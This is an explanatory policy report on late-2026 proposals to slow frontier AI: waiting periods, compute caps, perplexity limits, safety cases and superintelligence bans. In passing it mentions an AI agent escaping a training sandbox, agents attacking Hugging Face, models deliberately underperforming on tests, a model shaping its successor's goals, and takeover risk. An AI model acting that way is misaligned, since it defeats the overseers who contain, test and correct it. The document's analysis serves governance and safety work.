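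A company that refused to take part couldn't release its model and would pay at least $1 million a day while it broke the rules. Over a year, that is at least $365 million, a thousand times what New York will charge a developer for failing to file its disclosure statement.

The bill is milder than it first appears, because developers must take part in the tests but the ban on release doesn't depend on the results. A developer that cooperated could apparently release a model that did badly. The ban also wouldn't apply to internal use, because "deploy" means giving access to someone outside the company. Stricter rules might follow, since the department would have to send Congress a permanent plan within 360 days, with recommendations on standards or licensing. It would also have to prepare options, including nationalisation, for extreme cases. Unlike some later bills, this one wouldn't ban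 superintelligence. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

S. 2938 went to the Senate Commerce Committee on 29 September 2025, and Legisletter lists no action since then. Its only cosponsors are Blumenthal and one Republican.

Two other bills drew more public attention, but opponents blocked both in the Senate. Mark Warner, a Democrat, proposed an AI Safety Board with compulsory access to new models 45 days before release, compared with a maximum of 30 days in Trump's order. Companies would also have to report incidents within 72 hours or 30 days, depending on the incident. John Kennedy, a Republican, proposed an AI Kill Switch bill. The Center for American Progress describes the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, as early attempts to deal with some of the problems that the June interventions exposed. Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored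 the FRONTIER Act, wants civilian officials to oversee frontier AI, whereas Trump's order gives the central decision to the head of an intelligence agency.

Florida has instead asked a judge to halt new OpenAI models. This is the most severe of the measures aimed at a single company, but it has safeguards that the export-control letter lacked. OpenAI can answer the state's evidence, the judge has to give reasons for an order, and a higher court can overturn it. But an order would bind only OpenAI, not its competitors.

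## Limits proposed by Anthropic and OpenAI

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proposal for limits on their own industry. Both go well beyond the accord the two companies signed at the White House two months earlier. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a law letting the government stop a training run. OpenAI's leaders want the frontier labs to agree on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Neither proposal is binding yet, but both companies have slowed some of their own work.

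### From transparency to a power to block training

Until mid-2026 Anthropic mostly campaigned for transparency laws, and it supported the ones in California, New York and Illinois. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explained that detailed rules might have missed the real dangers because nobody had known what form the risks would take. He now thought the dangers were clear enough for binding regulation, partly because Anthropic's Mythos model was so good at hacking. He compared frontier models to aircraft and wanted a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration.

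Under the June plan, models above a compute threshold would have to undergo outside testing for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. A government agency could run the tests or authorise private organisations to do so. If the results showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block the model's deployment. Amodei also asked for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Critics said this protection was missing when the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models that same month.

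This plan did not restrict training. Amodei wrote that tougher rules might become necessary if AI came to look less like aircraft and more like weaponisable nuclear material, but he didn't want to propose them prematurely. By September he wanted to go further, partly because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He also wrote in the first *We Must Pace the Frontier* essay that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors. He proposed that companies accept embedded evaluators, like the supervisors who work inside some banks. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and their governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

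Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned this into an outline for US legislation with five principles. They would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post that summarises them:

1. Companies must assess the risks each time they start to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and must disclose serious incidents.
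2. Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, must test frontier models.
3. Embedded evaluators must have roughly an employee's access, so that they can judge whether a company's safety practices are adequate and work as described.
4. Companies must wait for a set period before they use a much more capable model to improve future ones.
5. Companies may not train or deploy models beyond certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match.

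The biggest change from June is that the government could block internal use and training as well as commercial release, if these posed an unacceptable risk to the public. This power would have covered the unreleased model behind the July attack. Amodei wants officials to follow a "well-defined administrative process" when they use it, so that they can't decide in secret or on a whim.

A good process would make these decisions more open, but they would still be difficult. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) doubts that officials can avoid contested judgement calls, because the science of risk assessment is so immature. He supports the power anyway because he trusts companies even less to weigh their own risks against the public interest. He is less keen on the fifth principle, which depends on similar judgements, and would rather cap the computing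 power that companies use for AI research.

### The waiting period

The fourth principle, the most original, concerns recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable ones. Amodei points out that this covers a wide range of activities. AI companies have for years used models for mundane jobs such as writing code to filter data. At the other extreme, a future model could build its successor, which would build the next one, without any human intervention or understanding. Amodei thinks models may be able to do this soon and that it would be dangerous for any company to let them.

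He proposes a compromise between the two extremes, a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days. During that time, a company could not use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to make future models more capable. A qualified government agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

The company's research would continue in the meantime, because its staff could keep using the previous model. The rule would keep the AI used in research two or three months behind the company's best model. It would also give safety staff and evaluators some time to find problems in a new model before it is used to develop the next one.

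A lot depends on what counts as "significantly greater". A company could split one large improvement into several small ones and argue that none was significant. Inspectors would also have to tell capability research apart from everything else a company does with its model, even though the same coding agent might both write a security tool and speed up a training program.

Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, and he used the group's forecasting model to estimate how much a waiting period would delay AI progress. He assumed that the rule began in January 2027 and covered every incremental improvement to an AI model, which he calls a generous assumption. In the forecast, a wait of 60 to 90 days delayed the full automation of AI research by about 2 months and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. These figures are medians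 of wide distributions, and Lifland describes the uncertainty as high.

The first result is about as long as a single waiting period, which makes sense if researchers are always working with a model that is two or three months old. The later milestone is delayed more, probably because AI would be doing most of the research by then, so using an outdated model would slow progress more. The exact numbers deserve little weight because they come from a forecasting model of how AI will speed up AI research, and nobody can check its predictions about full automation until that happens. Lifland considers waiting periods promising but would make them longer.

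### Anthropic's voluntary delays

Anthropic has adopted a much shorter wait. For 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", it won't use that model for research into making future models more capable. It can still use the model for safety and security work. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept this up throughout the period of rapid AI-driven progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about 2 weeks and the automation of white-collar work by about 4 weeks. He calls this delay "non-negligible" and sees some value in the practice.

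Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was more critical. He had earlier compared the race to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h, and had taken Amodei's September plan as an offer to slow down to 50. After reading the November essay, he changed the figure to 85. He assumes, optimistically in his view, six more generations of Claude models once self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, and the actual delay could be shorter because research continues during each wait.

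Anthropic adopted a wait of 14 days, while Amodei recommends 60 to 90. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) attributes the gap to the pressure of balancing safety against investors' demands. Amodei has said the company may lengthen the wait over time.

Anthropic also postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety and security by then. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes him as calling six weeks "very substantial", because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

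In Lifland's model, by contrast, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. The two views are compatible. Six weeks is a long time for a company to hold up its next product, but dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon as they otherwise would because Anthropic's other research continues.

The delay may have done more good by giving Anthropic time for safety and security work. Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, though that count is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were. It had already moved dozens of technical staff from capability work to safety and security, and more than 100 others are following. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) also reports this move.

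Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic has separately paused the general release of new frontier models. According to Parekh, the pause will last until the filters that catch misuse improve. It does not limit what the company trains or uses internally.

### Why Amodei rejects a full pause

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from the technology, and he believes companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

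In September, Amodei hoped that slowing down could allow an extra year or two of alignment research. But according to Parekh, Amodei thinks the US lead over China is rarely more than six to twelve months. If only US companies slowed down, they could lose that lead before the research was finished. The plan seems to need either a slowdown in China too or a longer US lead, which Amodei hopes to get from tighter export controls.

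Lifland thinks even two years would be far too short. He wants the US to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if those talks failed, and then as slowly as the US could without losing to China.

The two men agree on much, including most of the five principles. They disagree mainly about how long it will take to learn to make very capable AI safe, which nobody can reliably estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without much argument that good choices can make the risks very small. The criticism is fair because Amodei's case against a pause depends on that claim.

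### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

OpenAI reached its position over the autumn. In September its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution" and said he expected AI labs to slow down voluntarily (Insurance Journal, *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI*, 2026). A month later, *Does intelligence need a hard cap?* (Newton, 2026) described a growing push to limit how smart a language model can be, which AI executives, officials and non-profits had debated at a conference in Berkeley.

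Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, then took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes two principles. One is that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", which could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. The other is that developers should have to show they have sufficient safeguards before AI passes each new capability threshold. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models are doing.

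Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs complied, or what would happen to labs that didn't. They leave it to society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

That is about right for the first principle as it stands, because a limit with no number and no enforcer doesn't restrain anyone. The second has more substance because it puts the burden of proof on the developer. It closely resembles Amodei's fifth principle, but Amodei wants legislation, while OpenAI is asking the labs to agree among themselves.

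In September, OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a training sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep the agent away from other systems. The company says the pause came "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI itself decided when the pause would begin and end, as Anthropic did with its delays.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

To measure how capable a model is, OpenAI suggests perplexity, which it calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a test text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and assigns a probability to each possible next token. For a text of n tokens:

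perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) )

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the actual first token, p₂ the probability it gave to the second, and so on. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/4 would have a perplexity of 4, the same as if it were choosing at random among four equally likely options. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Lower perplexity is better, so a limit on capability would have to be a minimum perplexity. Researchers often report the natural logarithm of perplexity, known as log-perplexity or cross-entropy loss.

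In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that modern AI gets its intelligence mainly from learning to predict a very large body of data, so developers should track how well their models predict. Companies also keep finding ways to train better models with the same amount of compute. Unlike a compute limit, a limit on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts, would account for these gains.

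OpenAI published scores for 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. If the trend is real, it supports the companies' claim that progress has sped up. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve may come from how OpenAI made the measurements. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that the sample of code was small.

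Comparing companies is much harder. Each developer uses its own tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, and the formula averages over tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, so that the logarithms of their probabilities add up to −2,000 in both cases. One tokeniser cuts the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 800:

| | Tokens | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
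| Model A | 1,000 | 2,000 ÷ 1,000 = 2.0 | 7.4 |
| Model B | 800 | 2,000 ÷ 800 = 2.5 | 12.2 |

Model B looks much worse although it is just as good. OpenAI changed tokenisers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected its published scores for the change.

Averaging over characters would largely fix that problem, but the choice of test text would still matter. Repetitive code is easier to predict than a novel, so labs' scores would be comparable only if every lab used the same text. If OpenAI shared its private code as the test text, other labs could train on it and improve their scores without making their models smarter.

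Perplexity also doesn't measure the gains from post-training. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Nearly all of the company's progress between them came from post-training and from models that reason at length before they answer. A perplexity limit set just beyond GPT-4 might have permitted all of that progress. The measure is useful for tracking one company's pretraining over time, as Mowshowitz suggests, but a legal limit would need to combine it with tests of finished models.

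### Slowing down together and antitrust law

OpenAI argues that labs need shared rules so that the cautious ones don't fall behind. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter, published by AI company employees in July, had made much the same point. Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, quotes one signatory, Dean W. Ball, who says that most of the signers he knows expect AI-driven research to accelerate progress and want to slow it temporarily to a rate "still much faster than even today's".

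Competitors that agree to slow down together may break antitrust law, which forbids agreements that restrain trade. If the labs agreed to delay better models, their customers would be harmed, much as they would be if manufacturers agreed to cut production. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

He asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks about safety, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Altman said safety work need not wait for a waiver. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued the four companies, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement.

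The subscribers may struggle to prove this, since executives can say similar things in public without having agreed on anything. OpenAI's November proposal is riskier because, if the labs settled on a shared limit, a court would have an actual agreement to examine.

In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked a number of antitrust experts about a special exemption. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would help labs work out which conversations officials consider lawful, but it wouldn't prevent private lawsuits like the subscribers' suit.

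A law that imposed the same waiting period on every frontier company would avoid most of this trouble, because a company that obeys a law isn't making a deal with its rivals. A lab can also slow down alone, as Anthropic has done, but it bears the whole commercial cost.

### The charge of self-interest

Amodei writes that Anthropic's support for regulation has brought accusations of hype and of regulatory capture, or shaping the rules to suit itself. The capture accusation has some basis. Anthropic already works with embedded evaluators and has a waiting period, so a law requiring both would change less for Anthropic than for a rival with neither. Announcing the delays didn't hurt Anthropic with investors either. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the shares jumped on the news, and The Straits Times puts the rise at about 8% in early trading.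 But one morning's trading in a newly listed stock is weak evidence of what investors thought about the delays.

Other parts of the proposal count against the charge. The waiting period Amodei wants in law is at least four times as long as the one Anthropic has adopted. He would let states pass stricter rules than the federal government, and he says that complying with AI legislation shouldn't protect a company from liability for harm. A company that was only trying to protect itself would probably have asked for the opposite on state rules and liability.

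Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. He describes its strategy as a "Race to the Top", in which one company's good practices attract staff and customers until other companies copy them. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice won them over. He admits that the strategy works better when Anthropic is ahead, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz believes that even Anthropic's standards are far too low, and objects that this makes the bargain a poor one.

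OpenAI can cite its September pause and the perplexity scores, which Pachocki says give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands. These sacrifices are some evidence of good faith, but they are small compared with what either company might lose under a binding limit. Amodei calls Anthropic's voluntary steps experiments rather than permanent commitments, so the company could drop the 14-day wait without breaking a promise.

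## Caps on the computing power used for AI research

Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project want to slow AI development by limiting the computing power that companies use for research. Under their AI R&D compute cap, a company could use only a fixed share of its chips to make AI better, and would use the rest to serve customers or study safety. The cap would cover all the computing power used to improve AI, including experiments, training runs and the AI agents that do much of the research, whereas a cap on training compute would cover only the training of a single model.

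A cap on research compute would slow progress more as AI does more of the research. When people did nearly all of it, a company with plenty of chips could still run short of good researchers. AI agents, like experiments, run on chips, so as they take over the work, compute determines both how many researchers a company has and how many experiments they can run.

### Evidence that AI is speeding up research

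The best public evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

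To measure how fast Anthropic's models are improving, METR used the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4.

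*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, and Lorica adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That reason is plausible, but readers have to take METR's word for the conclusion. The redacted evidence may not settle the matter either, because METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

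Anthropic's public account was more reassuring than its private one. In August it said that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure was plausibly higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

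The acceleration may also have a less dramatic explanation. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024, with later additions) that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models and coding agents were still too weak to be the cause. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed only in late 2025, perhaps because it was getting the same one-time boost from reinforcement learning a year later. The lower figure of 1.4 for all developers combined fits this explanation fairly well, though METR suggests other reasons for it, such as Anthropic's models being less tuned to benchmarks.

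METR's second analysis found a roughly sevenfold acceleration in OpenAI's pretraining loss. Cotra and Denain got that figure by fitting two straight lines to the published scores, with the break in February 2026. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) thinks mundane causes explain most of the jump. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president described the model it finished around March as two years of research coming to fruition at once.

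The broader capability indices show no matching break. In a note of 5 December, METR suggested that models may differ in how well they use additional output, as reported in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's explanation is only a hypothesis, but the mismatch is a good reason not to read the sevenfold figure as a sevenfold rise in the pace of AI progress. The Anthropic assessment is the better argument for a cap because METR at least tried to separate AI's contribution from other causes.

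### Sorting and disclosing compute

The first version of the proposal appeared in August 2026 in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. It set minimum shares of compute for uses other than capabilities research, which is work that makes models more capable. For example, reserving 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research would leave 5% for capabilities research. Setting the customer share at 100% would amount to a pause.

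Because safety research is hard to tell apart from capabilities research, the August plan would require companies to publish the code and results from their safety compute, with limited exceptions. A company that used this compute to improve its models would pay the full cost but share the benefit with all its competitors. But researchers might avoid testing the company's production code to keep it from leaking, which would make their work less relevant. The plan would therefore start with a minimum of about 5% and raise it once the arrangement worked.

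In November, Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, turned the minimums into a maximum for capabilities research and worked out the accounting. A company would log every job on its chips, with the chip-hours used, who ran it and what data went in. It would convert different chips into a common unit, then use AI and human reviewers to sort the jobs. Any job that helps capabilities counts as capabilities research, even if it also helps safety. Dean and Larsen illustrate the change with made-up figures:

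| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research, including customer work reused for training | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Filters that catch misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The company would publish its figures regularly, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error rate. It would also describe around 30 randomly chosen projects that it had not counted as capabilities research, so outsiders could judge whether it was classifying projects honestly. An independent auditor would verify the report. Dean and Larsen would first put these disclosures in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, then move them to documents that carry heavier penalties for false statements, such as financial reports.

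They admit that basic auditing wouldn't catch a company determined to cheat, but think additional measures could keep the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of total compute, a company that reported 20% could be using 26%, which is 30% more than the cap allows.

Much of this accounting would be useful even without a cap, because regulators would need it to enforce other limits. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that a company could get around almost any restriction on research, including a waiting period, by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored chips.

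### What a threefold cut would do

Suppose a company has 1,000 units of compute and spends 60% of them on capabilities research. A regulator then imposes a cap of 20%:

research compute before = 1,000 × 0.60 = 600

research compute after = 1,000 × 0.20 = 200

The company's research compute falls from 600 units to 200, while its compute for everything else doubles from 400 to 800. It can now run only a third as many experiments of a given size, or a third as many AI agents of a given kind, and its largest possible training run over a given period is also a third as large.

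Progress would probably fall by less, because a company that has to choose will drop its least promising experiments first. One simple way to represent this is to assume that the pace of progress is proportional to research compute raised to some power *a*:

new pace ÷ old pace = (200 ÷ 600)^a

Progress falls to 33% of its old pace if *a* is 1, to 44% if it is 0.75, and to 58% if it is 0.5. Nobody knows the right value of *a*, and it could rise as AI agents replace human researchers, because the cut would then remove researchers as well as experiments.

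The cap is also a percentage of the company's total compute, so the amount of research compute it allows grows with that total. If the total doubled every year, research compute would be back to 600 units after about 19 months, although without the cap it would have reached 1,800 by then. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models how the length of the tasks AI can do depends on compute, and predicts that halving the growth rate of compute would halve the growth rate of task length. A fixed percentage cap reduces research compute once but then lets it grow as fast as before, so on that model it would delay progress more than it would slow the long-run trend.

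Better algorithms would offset the cut too. The same paper estimates that algorithmic progress makes a given amount of compute about 3.5 times as effective each year. At that rate, 200 units would do the work of 700 after a year, more than the company had before the cut. The cap should slow these gains, since they come partly from the research it restricts, but it wouldn't end them.

In a summary also titled *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" (a burst of progress driven by AI improving itself) by a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to set up something more durable.

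An economic objection to these caps is that slowing capabilities research may matter less than expanding safety research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a regulator who can impose only a limited loss of service on customers and a limited delay on progress. In the model, moving compute from customers to safety research early on cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. The best rule tested that also cut capabilities research improved on this by less than one percentage point. This result depends on how quickly extra compute makes AI safer, which nobody has measured, and on the assumption that the regulator won't accept long delays. But it suggests that a cap could lose much of its potential benefit if companies used nearly all the freed compute to serve customers.

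### Adjusting the cap as models improve

Under the August plan, the government would account for efficiency gains by measuring capability and adjusting the shares. If models improved faster than intended, regulators could reserve more compute for customers and safety. They would test companies' internal models as well as released ones, and keep some of the tests private so developers couldn't train for them.

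Companies would then have a reason to make their models do badly on the tests. The authors think auditors could catch this by training a model further on AI research tasks to see whether hidden ability appears, and by using AI to search the company's work for signs of deliberate underperformance.

A broad capability index seems a better basis for a limit than pretraining loss. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's pretraining-loss curve in December but warned of drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Companies held back on pretraining could shift their effort to reinforcement learning, which loss doesn't measure. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

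### Research relabelled as customer service

The easiest way to evade the cap would be to pass research off as work for customers. For example, a friendly outside firm could pay to use the company's model, generate training data with it and sell the data back. The August plan would ban companies from buying AI-generated data or training on customers' data. Dean and Larsen would instead count customer work towards the cap if it feeds into training. They worry most about research done on outside compute and about misclassified jobs, partly because both can happen without anyone openly lying.

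In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would count doubtful cases as capabilities activities, because they consider it much worse to miss real capabilities work than to count something harmless. They would largely ignore activities that use little compute. The simplest definition without loopholes would count everything an AI company does, but that would leave no compute for safety or customers, so they accept some loopholes in a narrower definition.

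*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, an independent proposal from June 2026, would combine a hard cap on research compute with a progressive tax on research compute below the cap. The tax would give a company some reason to use less than the maximum, but also a reason to mislabel research even when it was well under the cap.

### Restricting the models used for research

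Another option in the August plan is to limit which models may do research. The plan suggests allowing only models that finished training at least nine months earlier, a much longer version of Amodei's waiting period. Alternatively, the government could set a maximum capability score for any model used in research.

Either rule would delay the point at which AI could sabotage research or shape its successor to share its own goals. The public would also probably get new models before companies used them for research, giving society more time to respond. And if AI speeds up research only a little, using an older model would slow companies only slightly, so sceptics of rapid self-improvement have less reason to object.

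In the LessWrong post *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge caps to be about as good as deployment lags or slightly better. They expect progress under deployment lags to be faster at low capability levels and slower at high ones than under minimum compute shares. They favour combining caps and lags if politics allows, because a cap slows research immediately, while a lag matters more once AI does most of the research.

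California may try the combination. On 8 December 2026, state senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, which would impose both from 1 April 2027. It would cover developers that had spent over $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and trained at least one model above 10^25 FLOP. The bill doesn't yet give the percentage or the length of the wait. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, support it and have advised one of its co-sponsors, but they find serious gaps:

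- Models below 10^25 FLOP are exempt, so a company could do its research with newly trained small models. These can probably already beat the older, larger models that a wait of several months would allow.
- Companies could outsource research to start-ups that the cap doesn't cover.
- Independent checks on the compute figures would begin only in October 2028, 18 months after the cap.

The first gap could undo most of the bill's effect, because efficiency gains would keep making the exempt models more useful. The authors favor removing or revising the exemption.

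### The dispute over safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. Amodei's fifth principle is similar, since it would let companies pass capability thresholds if their safety and security had improved to match. In August the AI Futures Project itself called pacing AI development by safety cases its best guess at the ideal regime. Outside assessors would estimate the risk each company was running, and the government would set a maximum level of risk.

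The paper illustrates this with a limit of about 1% a month on the risk of an irreversible AI takeover. If three companies each ran that risk, the combined risk would reach 40% after 17 months. The paper supposes that the US might hold the risk to that level while staying ahead of China, compared with 75% at full speed. It calls the limit "enormously high" and notes that US aviation rules allow a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

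They nonetheless see several problems with using such a limit now. Assessors would have to put accurate numbers on risks that nobody understands well, and companies would press them to find their models safe. Assessors focused on the next few months may also neglect long-term safety research or the danger that a rival steals the model. A hostile government could use a subjective assessment to punish a company it disliked, whereas applying the same percentage to every company leaves much less room for favouritism. By December, Lifland was citing a newer post from the group that said safety-case pacing was not the right approach for now.

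The obvious objection to a cap is that it doesn't depend on how safe a system is. A company that monitors its agents closely gets the same allowance as one that doesn't, and neither gains anything by choosing a safer but less efficient design. If engineers caught a model trying to align its successor to itself, they should stop using that model, but the cap would only require them to keep their research within the 20% limit. The August plan accepts these points and adds that a constant percentage gains most of its extra time while models are still fairly weak, when that time is less valuable.

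Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, prefers blocking internal use of risky models, mainly as part of a risk-assessment regime. A proposal from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, falls between the two camps. The government would set risk thresholds for automated research, and incentives to move compute away from that research would apply only once a company crossed a threshold.

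The case for starting with a cap is fairly strong, because auditors can count chip-hours today and nobody can yet measure takeover risk to within a percentage point. But setting the cap still requires a judgement about risk, since the right choice between a 5% cap and a 20% cap depends on how dangerous the research is.

### Plan A and Plan B

The paper treats a US cap as a way to buy time. It put the US lead in raw capability at 4 to 8 months in August, and estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if the US halted. It therefore suggests that a domestic slowdown can gain about a year at most, while an international one could gain years or even decades.

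Plan A, from the group's scenario *AI 2040*, is a deal between the US and China to slow down together. It uses broadly the same tools as the domestic proposal but needs stronger checks, because a government can hide or tamper with hardware in ways that a company can't. *AI 2040* suggests modifying data centres so that they can run models but not train them. It would also make all AI research public, which the group would not ask of the US alone.

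During a long deal, chips that aren't used for research would pile up, and if the deal collapsed, both countries could use them all at once in an AI race. The paper proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", under which the chips would be destroyed if the agreement ended.

If talks fail and the Chinese leadership seems determined to race to superintelligence whatever happens, Lifland favours Plan B, a slow resumption of development. The US would also try to slow China down. The authors expect a domestic slowdown to help a little, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced algorithms to steal.

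## Bills in Congress to ban superintelligence and stop new data centres

A research cap or a waiting period would only slow AI development, but Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, wants Congress to forbid some of it. He has introduced one bill to ban superintelligence and pause work on the largest models, and another to stop companies building AI data centres. Congress has not passed either bill.

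### Defining superintelligence

Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence.

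The ban would cover both building and deploying it. As Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports, the bill has two definitions, and a system that meets either would be illegal:

- it beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks
- it is able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity

The ban would be permanent unless Congress passed another law to lift it. Unlike the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement, the bill sets no conditions for lifting the ban.

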